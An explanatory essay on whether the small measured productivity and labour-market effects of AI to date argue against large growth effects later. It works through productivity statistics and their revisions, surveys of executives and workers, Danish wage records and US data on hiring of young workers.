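# Whether the small measured productivity effects of AI so far count against large growth effects later

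## The argument and the quantities in it

Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic growth. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced the public to large language models, AI systems have improved fast and many people have started using them. In a poll from the first half of 2026, 41 percent of Canadians said they used AI more than once a week (Global News, *AI is not adding to Canada’s GDP*). Yet AI has hardly changed national productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues, four economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, judge its effect on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). They think the recent pickup in American productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI, which produces text, code and images.

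Published estimates of what AI will add to yearly growth over the coming decade nevertheless range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). It is hard to tell from the small effects so far whether large ones will follow. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes this difficulty for the labour market, where effects have also been muted. The data fit both a future in which AI changes little and the very beginning of one in which it changes work profoundly.

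### The quantities

Seven terms recur in the debate, and a law office can illustrate most of them.

- Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. A lawyer's paid review of a lease adds to it; a tenant who checks the lease at home with a chatbot adds nothing.
- Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If the office reviews 110 contracts in the hours that used to yield 100, its labour productivity has risen by 10 percent, whether the staff found a better method or the owner bought better machines.
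- Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, the part of growth that neither more work nor more equipment explains. If new machines raised the office's combined inputs by 4 percent, those 10 percent more contracts amount to a TFP gain of just under 6 percent.
- A percentage point is the unit for differences between percentages. Growth that goes from 2 to 3.5 percent a year has risen by 1.5 percentage points, although the rate itself is 75 percent higher.
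- A task is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract. The economic models in this debate treat jobs, and the whole economy, as collections of tasks.
- Exposure is the share of tasks, weighted by wages or GDP, that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024) cites a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania that put it at about 20 percent of US job tasks.
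- Adoption is the share of firms, workers or tasks that in fact use AI, and a figure means little until one knows which. In June 2025 the polling firm Gallup found that 19 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a week, according to Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*. That is adoption among workers, and it leaves open how many of their tasks AI touched.

Exposure to AI and adoption of it can differ widely. Carollo and colleagues describe rapid growth in use among consumers and firms, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. A small effect on the whole economy could therefore mean either that AI helps little where people use it or that people do not yet use it for much.

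The difference between labour productivity and TFP also matters. American labour productivity (in private business outside farming) rose 2.2 percent in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) attributes 0.8 points of that to TFP, 0.9 to more capital per hour of work and 0.4 to a more skilled workforce (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). GDP is an even less reliable sign of how much AI benefits its users. Companies are spending heavily on data centres, which adds to GDP in the countries where the equipment is made, even if the people who later use the AI gain little from it.

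### Levels and growth rates

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, and a growth effect is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate. Suppose an economy grows 2 percent a year and AI gives it a one-time productivity gain of 10 percent, spread over five years. Growth runs at nearly 4 percent for those five years and then falls back to 2. Output stays 10 percent above its old path for good, whereas under a growth effect the gap would keep widening. During the five years, nobody can tell from the growth rate alone which effect is occurring.

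The possible effects of AI can be compared with ordinary American growth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, TFP rose 0.9 percent a year between 1987 and 2025, and labour productivity rose 2.0 percent. GDP, which also grows with the number of people at work, has risen about 3 percent a year since 1947. Even famous booms have changed these rates by less than a percentage point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites earlier work showing that yearly TFP growth rose by 0.6 percentage points as information technology spread in the late 1990s.

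Against that background, compare three claims about AI over ten years.

| Claim or yardstick | Result after ten years |
|---|---|
| AI adds 0.66 percent in total | 0.66 percent above the path without AI |
| AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year | about 16 percent above the path without AI |
| Output grows 30 percent a year | about fourteen times today's output |
| Ordinary TFP growth, 0.9 percent a year | about 9 percent above today's level |
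| Ordinary labour productivity growth, 2 percent a year | about 22 percent above today's level |

The results come from compounding. 1.015 to the tenth power is 1.16, and 1.3 to the tenth power is 13.8. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add at most 0.66 percent to TFP in a decade, which is about nine months of ordinary TFP growth. The 1.5 points are a 2023 forecast for labour productivity from the bank Goldman Sachs. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses "explosive growth" to mean growth in world output of 30 percent a year. The 0.66 percent and the 1.5 points are additions to the growth that would happen without AI, whereas the 30 percent is total growth.

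Ten-year totals are easily mistaken for yearly rates. When Acemoglu's draft appeared with a figure of 0.71 percent, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), warned readers that this meant 0.07 percent a year. The AI Frontiers article makes this mistake when it compares Acemoglu's 0.71 percent with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which GDP grows 18 percent a year, and describes the difference as 25-fold. The 18 percent is for one year and the 0.71 percent is for ten, so the ratio of yearly rates is about 250. Even that is rough, since it compares total GDP growth with AI's contribution to productivity.

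### From small effects now to small effects later

The inference from today's figures to the future needs four premises.

1. Measured effects so far are small.
2. They are small because the technology offers little, and not because gains take time.
3. Later systems will do roughly the tasks that present ones do, at roughly similar savings.
4. Output responds roughly in proportion to what AI can do.

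Conclusion: later growth effects will be small.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that present AI is worth little even when firms make full use of it. Premise 3 extends this to future AI, and premise 4 connects it to output. The conclusion no longer follows if any of them fails. If firms need years to reorganise around AI, today's figures mostly reflect the preparation. If later systems can do work that present ones cannot do at all, the figures describe a technology that will be replaced. If output responds more than proportionally to AI's abilities, a modest widening of those abilities could raise growth a lot. Premise 4 can also fail in the opposite direction. Where tasks depend on one another, output may rise by less than AI's abilities do, so later effects could stay small even if premise 3 is false.

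The conclusion has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that later growth effects cannot be much larger than the present figures suggest. It requires all four premises to be at least approximately true. Hardly anyone defends it without a time limit. Acemoglu comes nearest, but his estimate covers ten years, and he told the journalist Nick Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human workers do (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He doubts that AGI is near, so for him premise 3 is a judgement about the coming decade and could turn out wrong.

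The weak version claims only that the data lower the odds of large growth effects. For that, small effects in 2026 need only be more likely in a world heading for modest change than in one heading for very fast growth. It is hard to say how much more likely they are. Korinek and colleagues model a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario up to 2030. By the end of the period, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth in the modest scenario, while the economy is growing 15 percent a year in the extreme one. Almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027. If the world resembles that model, forecasters can barely tell the scenarios apart using the 2026 figures. But the timing follows from the paths for AI that Korinek and colleagues chose as inputs, and they attach no probabilities to those paths. Small effects so far count more strongly against forecasts of a boom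 by 2025.

The AI Frontiers article shows how easy it is to confuse the two versions of the argument. It says the sceptics have the better case so far, because adoption is slow and hard tasks remain hard, and then adds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. But if the data favour the sceptics, they are evidence, even if weak. The proverb is a fair reply to the claim that the data set an upper limit on later growth effects, but not to the weaker claim that they make large effects less likely.

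### Two ways to arrive at a small number

Carollo and colleagues look at aggregate statistics and ask how much of the movement AI might explain. This approach covers the whole economy, but the statistics don't separate AI's contribution from everything else. TFP growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the growth of inputs. The influences on it listed by the Bureau of Labor Statistics include efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources, as well as technological change. TFP growth also fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. When it can change by 0.7 points in a year, an AI contribution of 0.07 points a year would be undetectable, and one several times larger would be hard to detect.

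Acemoglu starts from studies of single tasks instead. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each to estimate the gain for the whole economy. This isolates AI, but the result is a forecast, not a measurement. The calculation also assumes that AI over the next decade will resemble the AI in the studies (premise 3) and that output rises in proportion to the savings (premise 4). His figure therefore cannot serve as evidence for premise 1. Writers often cite it next to the official statistics as though the two confirmed each other, which assumes a good part of the conclusion.

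### The main positions

Most participants accept that effects so far are small and part ways over what comes next.

- Acemoglu expects a modest gain over the decade, because he thinks that firms will find it profitable to automate only about 5 percent of tasks.
- Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson expect gains to come late, because a technology with many uses first requires large investments in reorganisation that statistics miss; *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises this position, the "productivity J-curve".
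- Ege Erdil, formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that most of the future gains will come from tasks that AI cannot yet perform (Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*).
- Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti hold that even very capable AI will speed up growth only slowly, because the tasks that are hardest to improve (the "weak links") hold back the rest, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports.
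- Some builders of growth models think that growth above 30 percent a year is possible once AI automates most work, research included.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, where even moderate progress includes systems that finish coding jobs that take a person five days. Their GDP forecasts still stayed close to the historical trend. The median economist predicted growth of about 3.5 percent a year if AI progress is rapid, against 2.5 percent without that assumption. Their reasons were slow diffusion, shortages of energy and chips, and work in which human labour remains the bottleneck.

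Contrary to premise 3, most of these economists expect AI to outgrow its present abilities, and contrary to premise 2, many expect delays. Their estimates are still small. In the full paper on the survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement among experts mainly to different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less to different beliefs about how soon it will arrive.

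## Productivity effects measured so far

Premise 1 is that AI's measured effects are small. For productivity, the evidence is mostly American and comes from national statistics and from surveys, which cover AI directly but rely on what executives and workers believe about their own output. It suggests that AI has probably raised productivity a little, but too little to show up reliably in the national statistics.

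### How an AI effect would reach the statistics

If AI helps an insurance office process claims faster, the office can cut staff hours or handle more claims in the same hours. Either change raises its output per hour, and national labour productivity rises too once enough firms do the same. If staff instead spend the saved time on longer breaks or unnecessary memos, output per hour doesn't change, even though AI has sped up the work.

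Statisticians measure labour productivity by dividing an index of output by an index of hours, without observing any of these steps. *Productivity and Costs* (August 2026), the quarterly release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), gives a first estimate for the second quarter of 2026. Output of American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 1.7 percent and hours at 0.3 percent, so labour productivity grew at 1.4 percent. Anything that changes output or hours can change this result. Besides technology, BLS lists capital investment, the use of capacity, the organisation of production, managerial skill and the effort of the workforce, among other influences.

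The business cycle has long made productivity figures hard to interpret. Firms rarely adjust their staff as fast as their sales change. When demand falls, they keep people and machines they expect to need again, so output per hour drops. It jumps when demand returns and the same people produce more, even without any improvement in technology.

The data-centre boom is a newer one. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates that spending on data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to an Economist article republished by Mint. His calculation doesn't deduct imported equipment such as chips, so it overstates the domestic contribution. A building boom can raise output per hour if the firms doing the building produce more per hour than the average business.

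Average productivity also depends on who is working. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 of output an hour and 10 each produce $50. The average is $95. If five of the less productive workers leave, the average rises to about $97.40, a gain of 2.5 percent, although none of the remaining workers produces more. The Economist thinks something like this happened on a smaller scale in 2025, because tighter immigration policy removed workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, and firms employed fewer temporary staff. The headline measure excludes farms, so it can capture only part of the immigration effect.

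Weak hiring alongside decent economic growth proves little about AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in February 2026 that job creation and labour force growth had both been near zero over the previous year (Barr (2026), *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). With hardly any new workers available, employment would have stagnated even if no firm had used AI.

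### The dispute over 2025

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the Financial Times that AI had started to raise American productivity. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* summarises his reasoning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its count of new jobs by about 403,000, while GDP had grown at a rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter, so output had risen strongly with fewer workers than expected. He took this as a sign that firms were starting to benefit from their investment in reorganisation, in line with his J-curve theory.

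Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses introduce AI, so he has a commercial interest in this interpretation. He concedes that the data are noisy and that confirming a trend takes several quarters.

The job revision can have raised measured productivity by at most about a quarter of one percent. Lucia Mutikani of Reuters had reported in January that the economy added 584,000 jobs in 2025. The revision subtracted 403,000, leaving 181,000, which matches the 15,000 a month that The Economist cites. This removed more than two-thirds of the year's recorded job growth, but the United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so it lowered the estimate of total employment by only a quarter of one percent.

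The GDP figure behind Brynjolfsson's claim turned out to be too high. Ma (2026) reported the claim in Fortune on February 15, in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Five days later the official estimate of fourth-quarter growth came out at 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown. The Economist divided GDP by total hours worked and got productivity growth of about 1.9 percent for 2025, slightly below the long-run average of about 2 percent. It added that output had outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so such a gap is not unusual.

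BLS published its own first estimate of 2025 productivity growth in March, with figures that each side could cite. CME Group's *US*, a market calendar's summary of the release, reports that average productivity for the year grew 2.2 percent. The March edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) also reports growth of 2.8 percent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Both are legitimate ways to measure growth in the same year, and the 0.6-point difference between them is as large as most of the disagreement between Brynjolfsson and The Economist.

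By August, BLS had lowered its average for 2025 to 2.1 percent, which made The Economist's figure 0.2 points too low and Brynjolfsson's 0.6 points too high. Productivity growth slowed from 3.0 percent in 2024, rather than doubling as a reader of Fortune's headline might suppose. Growth in 2025 looks like a surge only when compared with the weak decade before.

The lowest of the competing figures comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. According to The Economist, research there puts underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding output driven by the investment boom. This measure is narrower than labour productivity, but some adjustment of this kind is needed to judge whether AI has made its users more efficient. The official TFP figure for 2025 is higher, at 0.8 percent. The two measures are constructed differently, and the gap between them is larger than any plausible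 estimate of AI's contribution that year. A result near zero also doesn't rule out a small gain from AI, since losses elsewhere could have offset it.

### What later revisions changed

Revisions have continued through 2026. The table gives quarterly growth in labour productivity outside farming, expressed as a yearly rate.

| Quarter | Earlier figure (percent) | Later figure (percent) |
|---|---|---|
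| Third quarter 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| First quarter 2026 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 3.6 | not yet revised |

US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the newest figures, released on November 5 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Economists had forecast 2.8 percent (Mutikani, *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*). Annual rates exaggerate such surprises because they show what would happen if one quarter's growth continued for four. Productivity rose by about 0.9 percent in the quarter itself. It was 2.1 percent higher than in the same quarter of 2025, which is close to the long-run average growth rate.

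In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a post that he keeps updating, the economist Alex Imas first wrote that the gains found in studies of individual workers had not reached the aggregate statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision, he wrote that the newest data did show signs of them. BLS then reduced its estimate of productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 from 2.8 percent to 1.8, as CME Group reported, and later to 1.6. The data for the third quarter of 2026 could tempt someone to change their view in the same way. Imas may still turn out to be right, but figures that change this much within months are a poor basis for changing one's mind in either direction.

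### Whether AI explains the pickup

American productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. But the current rate is only slightly above the average since 1947, which is 2.1 percent, so it may be a return to normal after a slow period that began with the financial crisis.

The timing makes it hard to credit AI with most of the acceleration in U.S. productivity growth. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates it to the beginning of 2023 and finds that productivity grew 2.7 percent a year from then until late 2025. ChatGPT was a few weeks old at the start of that period and could not have changed the output of a whole economy in its first months, though it may have contributed later.

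Carollo and colleagues also think that the pickup mostly predates generative AI. Their paper, which focuses on generative AI, appeared in November 2026, with most of the analysis completed in June. They do find large effects on other parts of the economy. Investment in data centres has surged, AI developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output, and higher prices for memory chips and other inputs have raised headline inflation.

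The same economists think AI will probably have "large and persistent productivity effects", despite the small effects so far. They regard it as a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, leads to further innovations and keeps improving. AI seems to them to do all three. Adoption is high and growing, developers are building new products such as coding assistants around the models, and the models keep getting better. The economists also say that AI already appears to speed up research and development, which could raise productivity further. They think productivity growth may increase over the next several years as the data-centre buildout continues and firms learn to use AI more effectively.

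They draw this classification from earlier work by Martin Baily and co-authors. Baily, Byrne and colleagues explain why it matters in a later article, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026). An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth while it spreads, then the effect fades as the market saturates. A general purpose technology keeps improving and prompting further inventions, so its effect lasts much longer. Inventions that improve the process of inventing can have a similarly lasting effect. Baily and colleagues still call generative AI's effect on labour productivity uncertain.

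Carollo and colleagues thus accept premise 1 and expect large effects anyway. They base this expectation on AI's resemblance to earlier general purpose technologies, not on productivity data, which so far show little effect. Economists call a technology general purpose partly because it contributed to productivity growth over many years, so the comparison is somewhat circular. "Large" also doesn't mean the explosive growth that some AI researchers expect. Steam power and electricity were general purpose technologies, and neither made output grow 30 percent a year.

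A study of separate industries supports the first half of their judgement. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that a small set of industries accounts for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that adopted more AI, but adoption explains little of the change in the national total. Both can be true because an industry that speeds up while using a lot of AI can be too small to move the national total much, while a large industry speeds up for some other reason. The link between adoption and growth could also run the other way, if firms that were already becoming more productive had more money and technical staff to try AI with. Çakır Melek and Miller take the pattern as a sign that adoption is still spreading.

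*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; 冯, 2026), an interview piece for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports Furman's view that AI has added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity has grown about 0.6 points a year faster than in the previous cycle, for a total excess of roughly 4 percent by mid-2026, so AI would account for about an eighth of it. Furman expects growth to settle near 2.5 percent a year, up from 1.5, and rejects the 10 percent a year that he says some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

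In the same piece Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more negative. He calculates that TFP did not drive the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025, and that it was shrinking in the 2026 data. The official accounts don't support the first claim, since TFP grew in both years. The second claim is weaker now that the slowdown in labour productivity he pointed to has largely disappeared from the data. After he spoke in July, BLS raised its figure for the first quarter and reported faster growth in the next two quarters. It has yet to publish TFP for 2026, which could still turn out weak.

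### How large an effect would have to be to stand out

A rough calculation shows what we could learn from the national figures even if nobody revised them. Labour productivity grew 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025. The standard deviation of these values, a measure of their spread around the average, is about 0.5 percentage points. Three years are too few for a trustworthy estimate, and they include no recession, so it is sensible to try 1 point as well.

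Now compare average growth over n years with AI against the 12 years of the 2007–2019 cycle. By the common rule of thumb, a difference stands out from chance if it is at least twice its standard error. If s is the standard deviation of yearly growth, the smallest such difference is

2 × s × √(1/n + 1/12).

| Years with AI | Smallest visible effect if s = 0.5 (points a year) | Smallest visible effect if s = 1 (points a year) |
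|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The formula treats years as independent, but a boom or slump usually lasts longer than a year, so the true thresholds are probably higher.

The gain Acemoglu expects would remain too small to detect throughout the period. Furman's half a percentage point would also be too small, since it comes to less than 0.15 points a year even if all of it arrived after ChatGPT. Goldman Sachs's forecast gain of 1.5 points a year would be detectable after about three years of full effect. Growth of 30 percent a year would be obvious without a statistical test.

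Growth from 2023 to 2025 averaged about 2.4 percent, roughly 0.9 percentage points above the earlier cycle. That increase is large enough to stand out if growth normally varies by half a point, but not if it varies by a whole point. This partly explains why competent economists disagree about whether anything has changed. Even an increase that stood out would show only that growth had changed, not how much of the change was due to AI.

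The national data make it very unlikely that AI is already adding two percentage points to annual productivity growth, because something else would have to be lowering growth by more than a point to hide it. But effects of zero and half a point a year are hard to tell apart in the data, and over a decade half a point a year would add up to more than seven times Acemoglu's estimate.

### What executives report

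Surveys can in principle pick up smaller effects, because respondents separate out AI's contribution themselves. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and others, reports the largest recent survey. Teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia asked nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Overall, 69 percent of the firms used AI.

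*High hopes*, by the investment writer Joachim Klement, reports a survey in which executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3 percent on average over the past three years. They expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three, nearly five times as much, and American and British executives expected their gains to grow eight- to tenfold. In a separate survey, American employees reported a past gain of 0.5 percent and expected a future gain of 0.9 percent.

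The gains are very unevenly distributed. The Economist noted that nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. If their gains were zero, the remaining tenth must have gained about 3 percent on average to produce the overall figure of 0.3 percent. Furman similarly says that most firms have yet to use AI on a large scale, some have lost productivity while their staff experiment with it, and perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and gained a lot.

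The survey is useful but weak evidence for premise 1, because executives have to compare their firm with an imaginary version that never had AI. The Decoder points out that many companies have no reliable way to measure the productivity of people who write reports or plan strategy, and without a baseline executives can only guess. A manager may fail to notice that a team saves an hour a week, or may credit AI with gains that came from something else. The forecasts are even weaker evidence, because people who have just spent money on a technology have reason to expect it to pay off. Even if the executives are right, 1.4 percent over three years is just under half a percentage point a year, which could easily go undetected in the national statistics.

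Another survey found somewhat larger gains. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms and described adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives reported positive effects and expected bigger ones. Gains exceeded 2 percent in high-skill services and finance, according to *Víkendář*, a Patria.cz column in Czech on the research. But measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. Baslandze and colleagues suggest this is because the benefits come mainly from better products and from reaching customers more effectively, which may take time to raise revenue per worker. Executives may instead be overestimating what AI has done for them, and it is hard to distinguish these explanations by surveying executives.

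Patria.cz reports that more capital per worker accounts for only about 15 percent of the short-run gain in labour productivity that the firms studied attribute to AI. A typical firm rents AI through subscriptions and books the cost as an expense, while technology companies own the data centres. If so, the heavy investment visible in GDP and the productivity gains among ordinary users occur largely in different firms, and an investment boom is weak evidence that users are becoming more productive.

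### From time saved to output

Surveys of workers, which start from the tasks, give higher estimates. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers how much time generative AI saves them. They averaged the savings over all workers, including those who don't use AI, and used a standard model of how hours become output to estimate a potential productivity gain of 1.1 percent. The gain is only potential because the calculation assumes that people use the time they save to do additional work of the usual value.

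Later data from Bick and colleagues, cited by The Economist, show that 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. The share of working hours in which people used it was far smaller but also rose, from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent by mid-2025.

The Economist used figures of this kind to estimate AI's contribution to growth. The share of work hours involving AI rose by 1.6 percentage points, and a review of studies in real workplaces found average productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent. Multiplying the two gives 0.24 to 0.48 points, close to the article's estimate of about 0.25 to 0.5 points over a year. The Economist calls this almost certainly too generous, since some workers waste the time they save and some AI output needs checking or correcting.

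Applying the same multiplication to all 5.7 percent of hours gives a total gain of 0.9 to 1.7 percent since people began using these tools. The estimate by Bick, Blandin and Deming falls within that range, but this is only modest confirmation because both calculations rely on their survey and assume that saved time becomes output.

Executives, by contrast, reported a gain of about 0.3 percent. The populations and periods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of at least threefold still needs explaining. Workers may overstate how much time they save, or they may save it and lose it to slack or to drafts that wait for someone else's approval. Output may also be rising in ways that executives haven't noticed yet. If the savings are real but wasted, firms could capture them later without any improvement in the technology, though they would have little to capture if the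 savings are imaginary.

### What GDP leaves out

Even with perfect data, the official productivity figures would miss some of AI's benefits. BLS's headline measure covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP. It excludes general government, nonprofit institutions and households, so a public school or a city planning office could use AI very effectively without affecting the measure.

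Quality improvements also make productivity hard to measure. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features. When a program costs 10 percent more because it does more, statisticians should count the increase as additional output. To the extent that they record it as inflation instead, they understate growth in real output and productivity.

People also use chatbots at home, often for free. To value this use, Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked people how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that Americans received $97 billion of consumer surplus from it in 2024, meaning value beyond what they paid. These answers are less reliable than market prices because people find it hard to put a price on something they have never had to give up.

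Even if the estimate of $97 billion is right, it is only about 0.3 percent of American GDP. Use has grown since, but if the value had tripled by 2026, it would still be about 1 percent of GDP, built up over several years. Adding it to the official figures would make AI's effect look noticeably larger, but growth would still fall short of a boom. GDP also missed the value people got from free search engines, maps and email, so anyone who adds AI's consumer surplus to today's growth should correct earlier decades' growth rates in the same way before comparing them.

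## Employment and wage effects measured so far

Premise 1 is easier to test for jobs than for productivity, because tax and payroll records directly show who works, for how long and at what pay. So far they show no broad loss of jobs to AI. Young people starting out in office work may be an exception, though economists disagree about whether AI caused their difficulties.

### Danish pay and hours

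The most precise evidence comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should have an early effect, such as software development, accounting, journalism and teaching, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models*, reported average time savings of 3 percent and no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation.

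A March 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), uses about 25,000 survey responses from late 2024 and follows pay and hours up to December of that year. The data therefore cover ChatGPT's first two years, when people mostly used chatbots built on models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They don't cover the systems of 2025 and 2026, which carry out much longer tasks on their own.

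Humlum and Vestergaard compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots already earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users before the release, and the gap has not widened since. The estimates rule out average effects above 2 percent on earnings or hours (the paper's 2025 version gave a limit of 1 percent). Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no measurable change in pay.

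A limit of 2 percent does not rule out a wage effect from time savings of only 3 percent. Suppose those savings raise a user's output by 3 percent. The study would have detected the rise in pay if employers had passed on the whole gain, but it could miss the 1.5 percent rise that would follow if they passed on half. The result is therefore compatible with the modest gains that workers report. It also provides no direct evidence about output, because the firms' financial records available to Humlum and Vestergaard end in 2022.

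In the survey, about 85 percent of users said they put at least some of the saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure. If they answered honestly, idleness is a poor explanation for the missing gains. But not all of the new work adds output. Many teachers, for instance, now spend time detecting homework written by AI.

Chatbot users did become more likely to switch occupations, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. They were too few to affect average earnings. The chatbot may have helped them into better jobs, or they may have started using it because the new job was unfamiliar.

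A comparison of users with non-users would miss an effect that affects both groups equally, such as a fall in pay across a whole occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also measured the 11 occupations' combined share of all Danish hours and earnings. It stayed at about 20 percent, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely, at least up to the end of 2024.

### Young workers in the United States

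More recent American payroll data look worse for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the other three.

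Brynjolfsson and colleagues' headline finding is that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Employment did not fall by 19 percent, and the figure isn't an estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated. They call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment of young workers fell behind because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Base pay hardly diverged. The decline in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment held steady or grew where people mostly use AI to help them do the task themselves.

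The job shortfall is small compared with total employment. In 2022, the exposed occupations had 57 percent of the jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25. Job growth for this age group was then 21 percentage points lower in those occupations than in less exposed ones, a shortfall of about 12 percent of the group's jobs. Since the group makes up less than a tenth of workers in the sample, the shortfall is at most 1.2 percent of all the sample's jobs, even if none of the young people affected found work in another occupation.

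The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was 2 points and could have been zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration.

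Occupations with high AI exposure employ many graduates, so anything that hurts young graduates can look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 percentage points to 9. They argue that the control may remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. That is plausible, but their own data still leave the size of the effect uncertain by a factor of two.

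### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work spread through many of the same occupations shortly before generative AI did. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains much of the fall in junior hiring. Juniors need supervision and learn from the people around them. Both are harder remotely, so firms with remote staff have more reason to hire experienced people.

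Lambert and Schindler test this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When analyzed separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a similar decline in the share of new hires who are junior. When both are included in the same regression, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later. Lambert and Schindler had no equally good measure of which firms used AI.

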